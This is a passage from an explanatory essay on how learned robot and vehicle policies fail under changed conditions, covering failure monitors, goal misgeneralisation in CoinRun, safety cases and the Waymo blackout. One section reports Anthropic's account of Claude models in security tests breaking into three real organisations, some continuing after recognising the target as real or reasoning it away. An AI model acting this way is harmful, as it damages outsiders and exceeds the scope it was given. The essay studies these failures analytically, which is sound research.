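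These limits affect the numbers more than the main finding, since a single task is enough to show that detectors with nearly identical AUROC can differ greatly in how many accidents they allow. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues had already made a related argument about neural networks that make predictions, in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022). They propose judging a monitor by whether it discards incorrect predictions, and show that comparing monitors by how well they detect novelty does not identify the one that best catches errors. A tester can check each of a classifier's predictions against the correct label, but a robot's individual actions have no such labels, so Haider and colleagues had to replay whole episodes.

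### Predicting failure directly

If novelty is a poor indicator of danger, a monitor could predict failure directly. One way is to train a classifier on examples of failure, which someone has to produce first. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) cites an experiment in which a robot had to collect about 2,000 runs over roughly two hours. More recent monitors therefore learn only from successful runs.

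In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) combine two warning signs. One is novelty in what the robot observes. To measure it, they train a network to copy the outputs of a second, randomly initialised network on observations from successful runs. The copy is less accurate on unfamiliar observations, so its error indicates novelty.

The other sign is the policy's uncertainty about what to do. The policy imitates human demonstrations and can produce different actions for the same observation, so the monitor samples many action sequences and measures their entropy, which is low when the samples fall into a few tight groups. Measuring the spread of the samples instead would be misleading, because a robot that can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right may have two very different plans without being uncertain about either.

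The monitor raises an alarm only when both signs, each summed over a short window, exceed their thresholds, so an unfamiliar object that the policy handles confidently causes no alarm. Römer and colleagues tested the monitor on five tasks, including block stacking in simulation and folding a rope into a pretzel shape with a real arm. The monitor predicted 91 percent of failures, on average after 30 percent of the maximum episode length, but it also raised an alarm in 35 percent of successful episodes. When either sign alone was enough for an alarm, it caught every failure but flagged 95 percent of successful episodes.

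Römer and colleagues also score how early an alarm comes. A correct alarm scores 1 minus the fraction of the episode that has passed, so one raised 30 percent of the way through gets 0.7. The final score averages this value over all failures, then averages the result with the share of successful episodes in which the monitor raised no alarm. A monitor that never raises an alarm scores 0.5, as does one that always raises it at the start. The researchers' method scored 0.65, and the best earlier method scored 0.60. They chose every method's window length and threshold type by its score on these same tasks, so both scores are probably somewhat too high.

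Two of the three threshold types tested address the problem of repeated checks by limiting the probability of any alarm during a whole successful episode. This guarantee applies only under normal conditions and requires enough data. With ten calibration episodes, as in the two real-robot tasks, even a threshold set at the highest score from any of the ten limits the probability of a false alarm only to 1 in 11 per successful episode. The results above come from the third threshold type, which has no such guarantee. With the first two, the monitor raised fewer false alarms but caught only 72 and 59 percent of failures.

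Whether an alarm 30 percent of the way through an episode comes early enough depends on the fallback, and Römer and colleagues did not test one. Sentinel, a monitor in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), aims only to detect failures as they occur, which may be too late for a falling box. For language-model agents, *StepSafe* (2026) counts an intervention as successful if it comes at or before the harmful step, because the monitor can block an action before it takes effect. The robot arm, by contrast, needs between 0.4 and 0.8 seconds of warning on average.

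Task failure is also different from harm, since a badly folded pretzel hurts nobody and an arm can drop a heavy box but still complete the task by delivering it. A monitor that predicted task failure perfectly would raise no alarm in the at least 12 heavy-box episodes that were both successful and safety-critical. The combined monitor might also react late to the heavy box, because the box looks normal until the arm lifts it and nothing before then would make the policy uncertain about how to pick it up.

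## Agents that stay skilled but pursue the wrong objective after a change

A monitor that predicts task failure depends on a definition of the task, which in an MDP is the reward. Researchers disagree about whether a change in the reward concerns robustness at all. The 2021 hazard table of Haider and colleagues has a column for the reward, R, and Wibowo and colleagues list the reward mechanism among their five components. Schott, Delas and colleagues set reward changes aside in their 2024 survey, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*. They argue that a policy needs the reward only during training, so changing it later poses no robustness problem in use.

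### A change that leaves behaviour untouched

The trajectory formula supports the survey's argument because it does not contain the reward. A frozen policy that does not take the reward as an input therefore behaves the same when only R changes.

In the toy warehouse, the perimeter route has a return of 5.39 because the vehicle earns 10 for reaching the dispatch desk. Suppose the operator turns the room with the desk into a first-aid post, so that each arrival now costs 10. The return of the same route falls to

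−1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × (−1 − 10) = −10.81,

and the vehicle drives exactly as it did the day before. Every delivery now does damage.

A detector that reads only observations and actions cannot detect this change. Its scores have the same distribution before and after the change, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5, and it raises alarms at the same rate as in training at every threshold. More data or a better network would not help. A monitor that received the new reward would detect the change at the first arrival, but a deployed agent usually has no access to the reward.

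Schott and colleagues are therefore right that a reward change cannot make a frozen policy act differently. But it can make the same actions useless or harmful, because the reward both trains the policy and serves as the standard by which the operator judges the result. After training ends, the reward no longer shapes the policy, but the operator continues to judge the vehicle. Most of the disagreement comes from this double use. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) separated the two uses by giving each test environment a performance function, hidden from the agent, that measures whether the agent behaves as intended.

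The survey's argument is also limited to policies that have stopped learning. Its examples of threats to energy systems include attackers who falsify the reward signals in energy pricing. An agent that keeps learning from such signals will change its behaviour.

### A coin that was always at the end of the level

An agent can also fail at its task even if the reward never changes, because training did not determine which of two objectives it should pursue. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a video game from the Procgen collection. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 for touching the coin, which ends the episode. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. In the test levels, the researchers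 put it in a random reachable place.

The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. They distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. They consider goal misgeneralisation potentially more dangerous because an agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states.

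The training data could not have prevented it. Compare the real reward, R_coin, with one that pays 10 for reaching the right end, R_end. In the training levels the two events coincide, so

R_coin(τ) = R_end(τ) for every trajectory τ that can occur in training.

Either reward function would have given the learning algorithm the same values, so the policy's objective depended on which one the network learns more easily. "Move right" is apparently easier to learn than "find the coin".

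In Wibowo and colleagues' scheme, a layout fixed at the start of an episode is part of the initial state, so moving the coin changes the starting distribution μ0 but not R or P. As with the oil spill, an engineer could describe the change differently, and might have left the coin's position out of the state because it never varied in training. Reaching the right end then earned 10 in training but usually earns 0 in the test, so the change belongs in the R column. Under that description, Schott and colleagues' survey would exclude it from robustness, although it is a clear case of a policy failing after its environment changed.

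Randomising the coin's position in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, even though an agent that ignores the coin in such a mix loses at most 2 percent of the maximum average return. More randomisation reduced misgeneralisation further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over only the rightmost 20 percent of each training level, and the resulting agent could still collect coins anywhere in a level.

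Langosco and colleagues also measured how often an agent would run into an invisible coin by accident. Even agents trained with the coin always at the end missed a visible coin less often than an invisible one, so the coin had some influence on them.

### Working out which goal the agent learned

The agent might have learned to move right, or it might have learned to run to the wall at the end of the level. To distinguish these, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right.

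The training method, PPO, also produces a critic, a network that estimates the value of each situation. Its estimates were highest just in front of the wall, and the coin had no discernible effect on them. The policy and the critic had thus learned two different wrong objectives from the same reward. An engineer who used the critic's estimates as a safety monitor would see them rise as the agent approached the wall, whether or not it had left the coin behind.

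The researchers found similar behaviour in three other games:

| Game | Training | Test | Behaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the upper right corner | Cheese anywhere | Goes to the corner |
| Maze with coloured objects | Goal is a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Chooses the gem in 89 percent of cases |
| Keys and chests (only chests earn a reward) | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collects all the keys before opening the last chests |

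To define the phenomenon formally, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a trajectory. One treats the policy as an agent that pursues some reward function R, and the other as a device d, a fixed rule without a goal:

p_agent(τ) = Σ η(R) p(τ | R), summed over reward functions,
p_device(τ) = Σ η(d) p(τ | d), summed over devices,

where η is the probability given to each reward function or device beforehand. A policy misgeneralises its goal if its reward in the test is low and, on average, the agent explanation fits its trajectories better.

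They computed both quantities for a small gridworld. The table gives negative logarithms, so a lower number means a better fit.

| Policy | Agent explanation | Device explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 |
| Goes to where the goal used to be | 14.1 | 30 |
| Memorised one route and gets lost | 72 | 69 |

The comparison identifies the policy that has lost its skill, but it classifies with equal confidence the other two as agents. Only the reward in the test shows which of them has the wrong goal, so the tester has to know the intended reward. Langosco and colleagues add that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

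### When informative levels are rare

Later work has treated this as a general problem. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that an agent may learn the wrong goal if its training environment gives it no way to tell two goals apart. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to use an agent's training history to predict what it will pursue. Its experiments train agents to seek one object, or two different objects one after the other, and then measure how often they choose each object when both are present.

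Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues asked how many informative levels an agent needs in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). They call a level "distinguishing" if a policy that is optimal for the wrong objective can fall more than C short of the best return for the right objective. All returns lie between 0 and 1. A share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the deployment levels are distinguishing.

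Training never finds the exact optimum, so suppose it can stop at any policy within ε of the best average return. A policy that pursues the wrong objective can lose at most 1 in each distinguishing level and nothing elsewhere, so its average loss in training is at most α. If α ≤ ε, training may stop at such a policy, which can then lose more than βC in deployment. With α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 1 and C = 0.8, the policy loses at most 0.01 in training but can lose more than 0.8 in deployment. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible; the learning algorithm may still find the right objective.

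Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training against regret, the difference between the best possible return in a level θ and the policy's own:

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ).

An adversary picks the levels where the policy's regret is highest, and the policy learns to keep that regret low. If the policy can see the whole level, a single policy can in principle act optimally in every level, so the lowest achievable maximum regret is 0. A policy within ε of this optimum has a regret of at most ε in every level, and so under any mixture of levels in deployment.

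Regret can distinguish between policies that have the same worst-case return in a robust MDP. Suppose one maze has its cheese walled off. Every policy earns 0 there, so every policy has the same worst-case return, and the robust objective does not favour one that looks for cheese. The regret in that maze is also 0, so the adversary instead chooses mazes in which the agent ignored cheese it could have reached. Abdel Sadek and colleagues confirm that worst-case training can misgeneralise when some levels have a low maximum return.

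The experiments compared domain randomisation with regret-based training in three gridworlds. With domain randomisation, agents in two of the games pursued the wrong objective until about 10 percent of the training levels distinguished it from the intended one. In the third game, 1 percent was enough, so the 2 percent that worked in CoinRun is not a general rule. In the game where the cheese is usually in the corner, all the regret-based methods generalised correctly at 1 percent. Training with the strongest adversary, which could edit levels and knew the best possible return in each, worked in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001 percent.

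Such an adversary is rarely available in real training. In the game with keys and chests, where an agent rarely achieves a high return by chance, the level-editing method did worse than domain randomisation when it had to estimate the best possible return from the agent's own attempts. If no training level is distinguishing, an adversary that only selects from those levels cannot find one. The guarantee also assumes that the reward is reliable for the right objective in distinguishing levels, but the researchers acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in these rare cases.

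*CoinRun* (2023) tried to do without that reward. Its agent, ACE, kept learning in the test levels without any reward information, and the paper reports that it generalised to the correct goal. An agent can observe in new levels that the coin is no longer always at the right end, but without a reward it cannot tell which of the two the designer wanted, so its preference for the coin has to come from the method's assumptions.

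### Three organisations outside the exercise

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the tests as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target's machines and retrieve hidden information, the flag. The prompt stated that the models were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that provided the test environment. The prompt set no limits on where to look for the flag.

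Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model gained unauthorised access to real systems, about one in 23,500. In the most serious incident, a model gained access to a database with several hundred rows of an organisation's production data. In another, a model's code ran on 15 real systems. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed anything. All of this is Anthropic's own account, repeated in press reports such as PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). At the time of the disclosure, Anthropic was discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

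Anthropic does not analyse the incidents as changes to an MDP, but they can be described as a change from the environment the evaluators intended to the one they ran. In the intended sealed network, no command can affect an outsider. With the open connection, the same command can change a stranger's computer, so the transitions P were different. The prompt was the same in both, and as with the mirrored camera, the first observation contained no sign of the difference. Evidence appeared only once the models acted.

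The objective can be written as

score(τ) = F(τ) − λH(τ),

where F is 1 if the model retrieves the flag and 0 otherwise, H is the harm to outsiders, and λ is the weight on that harm. The task as set had λ = 0. In a sealed network H is always 0, so every value of λ gives the same score, and a test in such a network cannot distinguish a model that would avoid harming outsiders from one that would not. The coin and the right end of the level coincided in the same way.

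Unlike the CoinRun agent, which failed at the objective its designers had specified, the models in these incidents pursued the objective they were given. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the coin experiment as its example of goal misgeneralisation. The incidents are closer to what it calls goal misspecification, in which the objective is an imperfect proxy for the intended one. Anthropic found no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. Anthropic is judging its own product here, although it also concedes that one model went to lengths that fell short of ideal behaviour.

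The task put no weight on outsiders, but the models may have learned to do so from their safety training. Suppose retrieving the flag is worth g, and a model assigns probability b to its target being outside the exercise. Continuing is then worth g − λbH. With g = 1 and λH = 50, the model should stop once b exceeds 0.02. It would continue if λ were 0, but also if λ were large and b were close to 0.

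The three models behaved differently as evidence accumulated. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually identified the target as real in its reasoning but continued the attack. In two of those runs, it explained the real company away as part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 correctly considered that it might be on the real internet, then returned to the conclusion that everything was simulated. An internal research model stopped after it found that its target had no connection to the exercise, which suggests that its behaviour depended on more than the flag. For the other two models, the record does not show whether their behaviour came from giving little weight to harm or from a wrong belief about the target. Anthropic warns against firm conclusions because these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison.

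### What the three families could have done

Robust training could have included an open connection among the possible environments. But with λ = 0, the worst environment is the one in which the flag is hardest to retrieve, and nothing in the objective would discourage the policy from harming outsiders. A limit on safety cost would discourage such harm, but only after someone had defined H. Regret-based training can work in CoinRun because the designer has already defined the correct reward.

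Domain adaptation with DARC would not change the agent's behavior in CoinRun. DARC's correction compares the transitions of two environments, and moving the coin doesn't change the game's physics, so the correction would be zero and the agent would still run to the right. In the security tests, the sealed network contains no transitions that reach an outsider's machine, so the correction would never apply to those transitions. Collecting data from the target environment would have meant running more attacks over a live connection.

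Detectors might help in only some of these cases. In CoinRun, a dynamics model such as PEDM would still predict the agent's movements correctly and raise no alarm. An image-based detector might flag a coin in an unfamiliar place, but it would do so whether or not the agent then collected the coin. An alarm could at least prompt the agent to ask for help, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention research on agents that consult an expert, for a penalty, in unfamiliar situations. In the security tests, an alarm did not have to depend on novelty, because the evaluators could have forbidden any traffic from leaving the test network and ended the run when some did. Anthropic says that measures such as checking internet access before the tests and monitoring the logs in real time could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

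### Rewards that nobody wrote down

To record a reward change, an engineer must compare two functions, R before the change and R′ after it. The maze with coloured objects shows how this comparison can fail. The designers rewarded the agent for reaching a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The training reward does not determine which is correct, so Langosco and colleagues call choosing the gem misgeneralisation only if the agent was meant to collect lines.

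In the security tests, the written score was the same with and without the connection, so the R column would stay empty. That score already differed from what the evaluators wanted before anyone connected the network. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* uses the term "side effect" for a change that a system makes but its objective does not specify. It cites a 2016 argument by Amodei and colleagues that designers who ask for a task often mean the task subject to common-sense constraints on the environment.

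Some of those constraints are easy to write. Anthropic thinks the models would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope. The evaluators could have written such a rule without foreseeing the faulty configuration, because it applies whether or not the network is sealed. But they would still have had to recognise that a test on fictional companies could affect real ones.

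## Safety cases, operating limits and fallback for autonomous vehicles

Before an autonomous vehicle goes into service, its makers have to state the conditions it is designed to operate in. This operational design domain (ODD) can limit the area, road types, speed, weather and time of day. The ODD of a warehouse vehicle might include indoor aisles, speeds up to 2 metres per second and floors with a friction coefficient of at least 0.3, and exclude visitors.

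The ODD also limits what the makers have to show. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), they usually show it with a safety case, which combines documented evidence with a structured chain of arguments that the system meets its safety requirements in the specified environment. The safety case does not support any claim about the vehicle outside the ODD. Because environments change, it also has to explain how the operator will notice after deployment that an assumption in the safety case has failed.

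Some risk remains after every protective measure. In a safety case, the makers have to argue that this residual risk is acceptable, for example because it stays below a limit of 1 injury per 10,000 missions.

### Hazards without a fault

For road vehicles, ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a broken brake sensor. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation. If a vehicle brakes as its software commands and still slides into a worker on an oily floor, the hazard falls under ISO 21448. Many disturbances to an MDP also fall under it, because a frozen policy still behaves as trained when the environment changes.

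ISO 21448 classifies scenarios by whether engineers know about them and, separately, by whether they are hazardous. Engineers deal with known hazardous scenarios by improving the design or narrowing the ODD. They search for unknown hazardous scenarios through testing, until the evidence suggests that the remaining risk is acceptable. Unknown scenarios can also be harmless, but the robot arm's detectors largely failed to distinguish these from hazardous ones.

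ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this approach to machine learning in road vehicles. Engineers cannot tell from a trained network's parameters how it recognises a pedestrian, so the specification treats the data as part of the design. Makers must derive safety requirements for the learned component, check the training and test data against them, assemble the evidence into an assurance argument and keep monitoring the component in use. The specification describes this process but leaves makers to set numerical targets, such as a detection rate.

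### Robustness in European law

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, in the text published by the Future of Life Institute, requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. It doesn't set a numerical threshold either. Makers may achieve this resilience through redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans.

These obligations were originally due to apply to high-risk systems in general from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in products listed in Annex I, Section A.

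Article 15 does not directly bind a robotaxi or a warehouse vehicle on either date. The Act lists motor vehicles in Section B of Annex I, which leaves the detailed requirements to vehicle law. The Omnibus moved machinery, which includes warehouse vehicles, from Section A to Section B, according to the law firm Cooley. The European Commission can instead add requirements for high-risk AI under the Machinery Regulation, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*.

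### A factory vehicle and unfamiliar obstacles

*Towards Safety Assurance of Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Schmoeller Roza, Hadwiger and colleagues, 2023) examines how an OOD detector could support a safety case for an automated guided vehicle. The argument is that the policy is acceptably safe among obstacles like those in training, a monitor recognises situations that are different, and a safe control policy then takes over. The fallback could be as simple as "stop and wait for help". Although ISO 21448 is a standard for road vehicles, the researchers consider it a better basis for this argument than traditional functional safety standards.

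They tested part of the second step in a simulated warehouse. A path planner proposed a route to a pallet without accounting for obstacles. The reinforcement learning agent received a camera image and the positions of the vehicle and the goal, and it could override the planner's route to avoid a collision. It received a reward of 100 for reaching the goal, a penalty of 100 for hitting an obstacle, and a penalty of 0.1 for each step that clearly deviated from the proposed command. They trained the agent with blue and dark red obstacles and tested it with green ones of different shapes.

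The monitor was a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. The researchers trained it on 20,000 images of the familiar warehouse. Its uncertainty score for an image x is

U(x) = ELBO(x) / ELBO_max,

where the ELBO (evidence lower bound) is a lower bound on the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the image, and ELBO_max is its highest value on familiar images. If the highest value is −50 and a new image has −200, the score is 4.

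The agent drove for 10,000 steps among the green obstacles, or about 70 episodes. Uncertainty was high in some of the episodes that ended in a crash and in very few of the others. But some crashes occurred at low uncertainty, for which Schmoeller Roza and colleagues give three possible reasons: the agent may have learned too little, the monitor may have been inaccurate, or the vehicle may have hit a wall, which was not new to the agent. In the familiar warehouse, the uncertainty scores were much lower and more consistent.

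The small number of high scores in crash-free episodes cannot be compared with the robot arm's false-positive rates, although it looks better. The researchers scored only the last state of each episode, whereas a working monitor would check all of the roughly 140 steps. In an episode that ended in a crash, the last state is the moment of the crash, when a warning is too late. The experiment therefore shows some association between uncertainty and crashes but does not measure buffer time.

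The monitor also reproduced the floor's texture poorly. Schmoeller Roza and colleagues consider this unimportant in their test, but note that it would need investigation if the floor could have oil, cracks or holes.

The paper suggests turning uncertainty into an upper limit on risk. If a state has a 30 percent probability of being out of distribution, the probability of a failure caused by the shift should be below 30 percent. This requires a calibrated probability, but the score U is not one. The limits also add up over an episode. A limit of 1 percent at each of 140 steps gives a total of 140 percent, which does not limit the risk because a probability cannot exceed 100 percent. The researchers leave the choice of a fallback for future work, although the third step of the argument depends on it.

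Two years later, Hodge and colleagues reviewed the field and found similar gaps. Some researchers judge how safely a detector will operate by its accuracy or recall, and so treat "out of distribution" as if it meant "unsafe". Most studies examine how unfamiliar data affect the learned component, but not how this in turn affects the whole vehicle. Hodge and colleagues recommend measurable requirements, such as a maximum false-positive rate at a given true-positive rate. For such a requirement to measure safety, a true positive would have to be an alarm that comes in time to prevent an accident, as in the robot-arm experiment.

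### Three boundaries that do not coincide

*A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma et al., 2022) notes that researchers have no generally agreed definition of out-of-distribution data, and that how large an uncertainty set should be is often unclear. A safety case needs to specify what counts as out-of-distribution, the size of the uncertainty set and the operational design domain (ODD), because the boundaries these set can differ.

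Suppose a vehicle learned to drive in a simulator with blue and red obstacles, an outdoor loading yard, and friction between 0.5 and 0.7. A robust training method then extended the friction range to 0.4–0.8. The operational design domain (ODD) allows obstacles of any colour and friction down to 0.3, but excludes the yard.

| Situation | Training data | Uncertainty set | ODD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green crate on a dry floor | Outside | Inside | Inside |
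| Wet floor with friction 0.35 | Outside | Outside | Inside |
| Dry outdoor yard | Inside | Inside | Outside |

A strict image detector would stop the vehicle for the green crate, although the crate does not change how the vehicle brakes.

The wet floor is more dangerous. At 2 metres per second and friction 0.4, the worst case in the set, the vehicle needs 0.51 metres to stop. If the policy keeps the vehicle exactly that far from a worker, at friction 0.35 it will reach the worker at 0.7 metres per second. The ODD permits operation on this floor, so the safety case covers a condition outside the robust method's guarantee.

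Nothing in the yard should trigger an out-of-distribution detector, and the friction there is within the uncertainty set. But the hazard analysis may not have covered reversing lorries, because the yard was out of scope. Here the vehicle needs a map with a boundary it must not cross.

Even a vehicle inside all three boundaries can fail. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic sign detector for European roads. A Chinese sign is outside its ODD, and a rare European sign may appear too seldom in the training data. The model may also fail to learn a particular sign because the training settings with the best overall score worked poorly for that sign. Only testing the model's competence would reveal this gap.

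### Calculating the remaining risk

A detector and its fallback contribute to a safety case by reducing harm, and a simple calculation shows by how much. Suppose a vehicle meets an unknown situation in 1 of 1,000 missions. If the detector misses it, harm follows with probability 0.3. If the alarm comes in time, the fallback lowers that probability to 0.03. For timely detection, take 0.65, PEDM's average true-positive rate in the robot-arm experiment. The expected harm per mission is then

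0.001 × (0.65 × 0.03 + 0.35 × 0.3) = 0.0001245,

or about 1.2 harms per 10,000 missions. Without a detector, it would be 3.

| Assumption | Harms per 10,000 missions |
|---|---|
| No detector | 3.00 |
| Detector and fallback as above | 1.25 |
| Timely detection raised to 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Harm after fallback halved to 0.015 | 1.15 |
| Unknown situations half as frequent | 0.62 |

If the limit is 1 harm per 10,000 missions, the original system fails. A better fallback alone cannot fix this, because missed situations already cause 1.05 harms per 10,000 missions. Either the probability of timely detection would have to rise to about 0.74, or a narrower ODD would have to make unknown situations rarer. Narrowing the ODD helps only if the vehicle can tell when it is leaving it.

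The calculation omits false alarms. At the robot arm's alarm threshold, up to 39 percent of normal 50-step missions would include a false alarm. If an unnecessary stop causes harm in 1 of 1,000 cases, for example because another vehicle hits the stopped vehicle, these stops add 3.9 harms per 10,000 missions. The total would be about 5.1, more than with no detector.

The calculation also assumes that the detector is equally likely to miss mild and severe situations. If the missed situations instead lead to harm with probability 0.5, while the average over all unknown situations stays at 0.3, the result rises from 1.2 to 1.9. Another assumption is that the probability of harm after a stop, 0.03, does not depend on how many other vehicles have stopped.

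### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The outage affected 130,000 homes and businesses, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at or in the middle of intersections. Waymo suspended its service and resumed it a day later.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's vehicles treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they may proceed. During one large power outage, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day. The outage also caused a sudden rise in requests for confirmation, and the resulting backlog delayed the answers and added to the congestion. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment and says that they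 worked in smaller outages.

This episode is relevant to fallback policies regardless of how the driving software was trained. A request for confirmation works much like an alarm, because the vehicle waits for someone else to decide.

At a hearing in March, city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. But Waymo operated only a little more than 800 vehicles in the Bay Area (Jacobs, *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*), so SFCTA's figure probably counts stops, some of them by the same vehicle.

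According to SFCTA, someone had to retrieve a vehicle manually in at least 63 cases. Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that one caller waited 53 minutes.

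A stationary taxi can cause these delays without hitting anyone. In a safety case based only on collisions, each of these stops would count as a success, even when an ambulance was waiting behind the taxi.

An engineer who applied the three boundaries to one vehicle at a time would not have found the problem either. Waymo had designed its vehicles to handle a dark traffic light, and they usually did. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo's product director told the hearing that the vehicles got through the early stages of the blackout without many problems. Requests for help increased as the outage continued into the evening. The remote team was prepared for occasional requests, but many vehicles needed an answer at the same time.

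### When every fallback starts at once

A simple example shows why the average risk does not reveal this. Suppose 1,000 vehicles each run one mission, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of meeting an unknown situation. On average, one vehicle will meet such a situation. If the situations are independent, more than five vehicles are affected in only about 6 of 10,000 rounds of missions, so a remote team that can help five at once is nearly always enough.

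Suppose a single event, such as a power cut, affects all 1,000 vehicles in 1 of 1,000 rounds and none in the others. The average is still one vehicle per round, but if the probability of timely detection is 0.65, about 650 vehicles stop and ask for help together. If the probability of harm after a stop then rises from 0.03 to 0.1, the expected harm rises from 1.2 to 1.7 per 10,000 missions. If that probability rises to 0.3, the expected harm is 3 per 10,000 missions and the detector has no benefit.

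Waiting times can grow even when demand is only slightly above capacity. If a remote team can answer 20 requests per minute and 30 arrive, the backlog grows by 10 per minute. After 20 minutes, 200 vehicles are waiting, and the newest request will take 10 minutes to reach the front of the queue.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith points out that stalled robotaxis also blocked one another. A remote assistant may have to move one vehicle before another can follow an instruction, which is difficult in a system that treats each vehicle independently. Smith also warns that a power cut could disable wireless communication, so that remote assistance would fail when the vehicles needed it.

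A better fallback would depend less on help. Safety engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable state that a vehicle should reach when it cannot continue its trip. Smith has long argued that the definition needs a minimum standard, and that a vehicle may not deserve to be classified as fully self-driving within its ODD if it pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not. Pulling over would keep the lane clear, but it requires free space, which is scarce when hundreds of vehicles need it. Waymo eventually told its fleet to pull over and brought the vehicles back to its depots in waves.

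Waymo has since changed its system so that it can tell the whole fleet about a regional outage. Vehicles can then cross dark intersections without asking for confirmation. This reduces requests, but it removes a check that Waymo had introduced for safety, and a wrong message would reach every vehicle at once. The safety case therefore needs evidence that the vehicles cross dark intersections safely without the check.

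Outages are only one possible shared cause. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that regulators should require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. He and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, also want extra permit requirements for fleets above a certain size.

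An operating limit for the whole fleet could be the basis for such requirements. If a remote team can answer 20 requests per minute and no vehicle may wait longer than 5 minutes, a fleet operator could have at most 100 vehicles in an area that one power cut can affect, assuming each asks for help once. The limit would be lower if vehicles asked again at the next dark intersection. At the March hearing, Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to vehicles. San Francisco would need that ratio to calculate its own limit.
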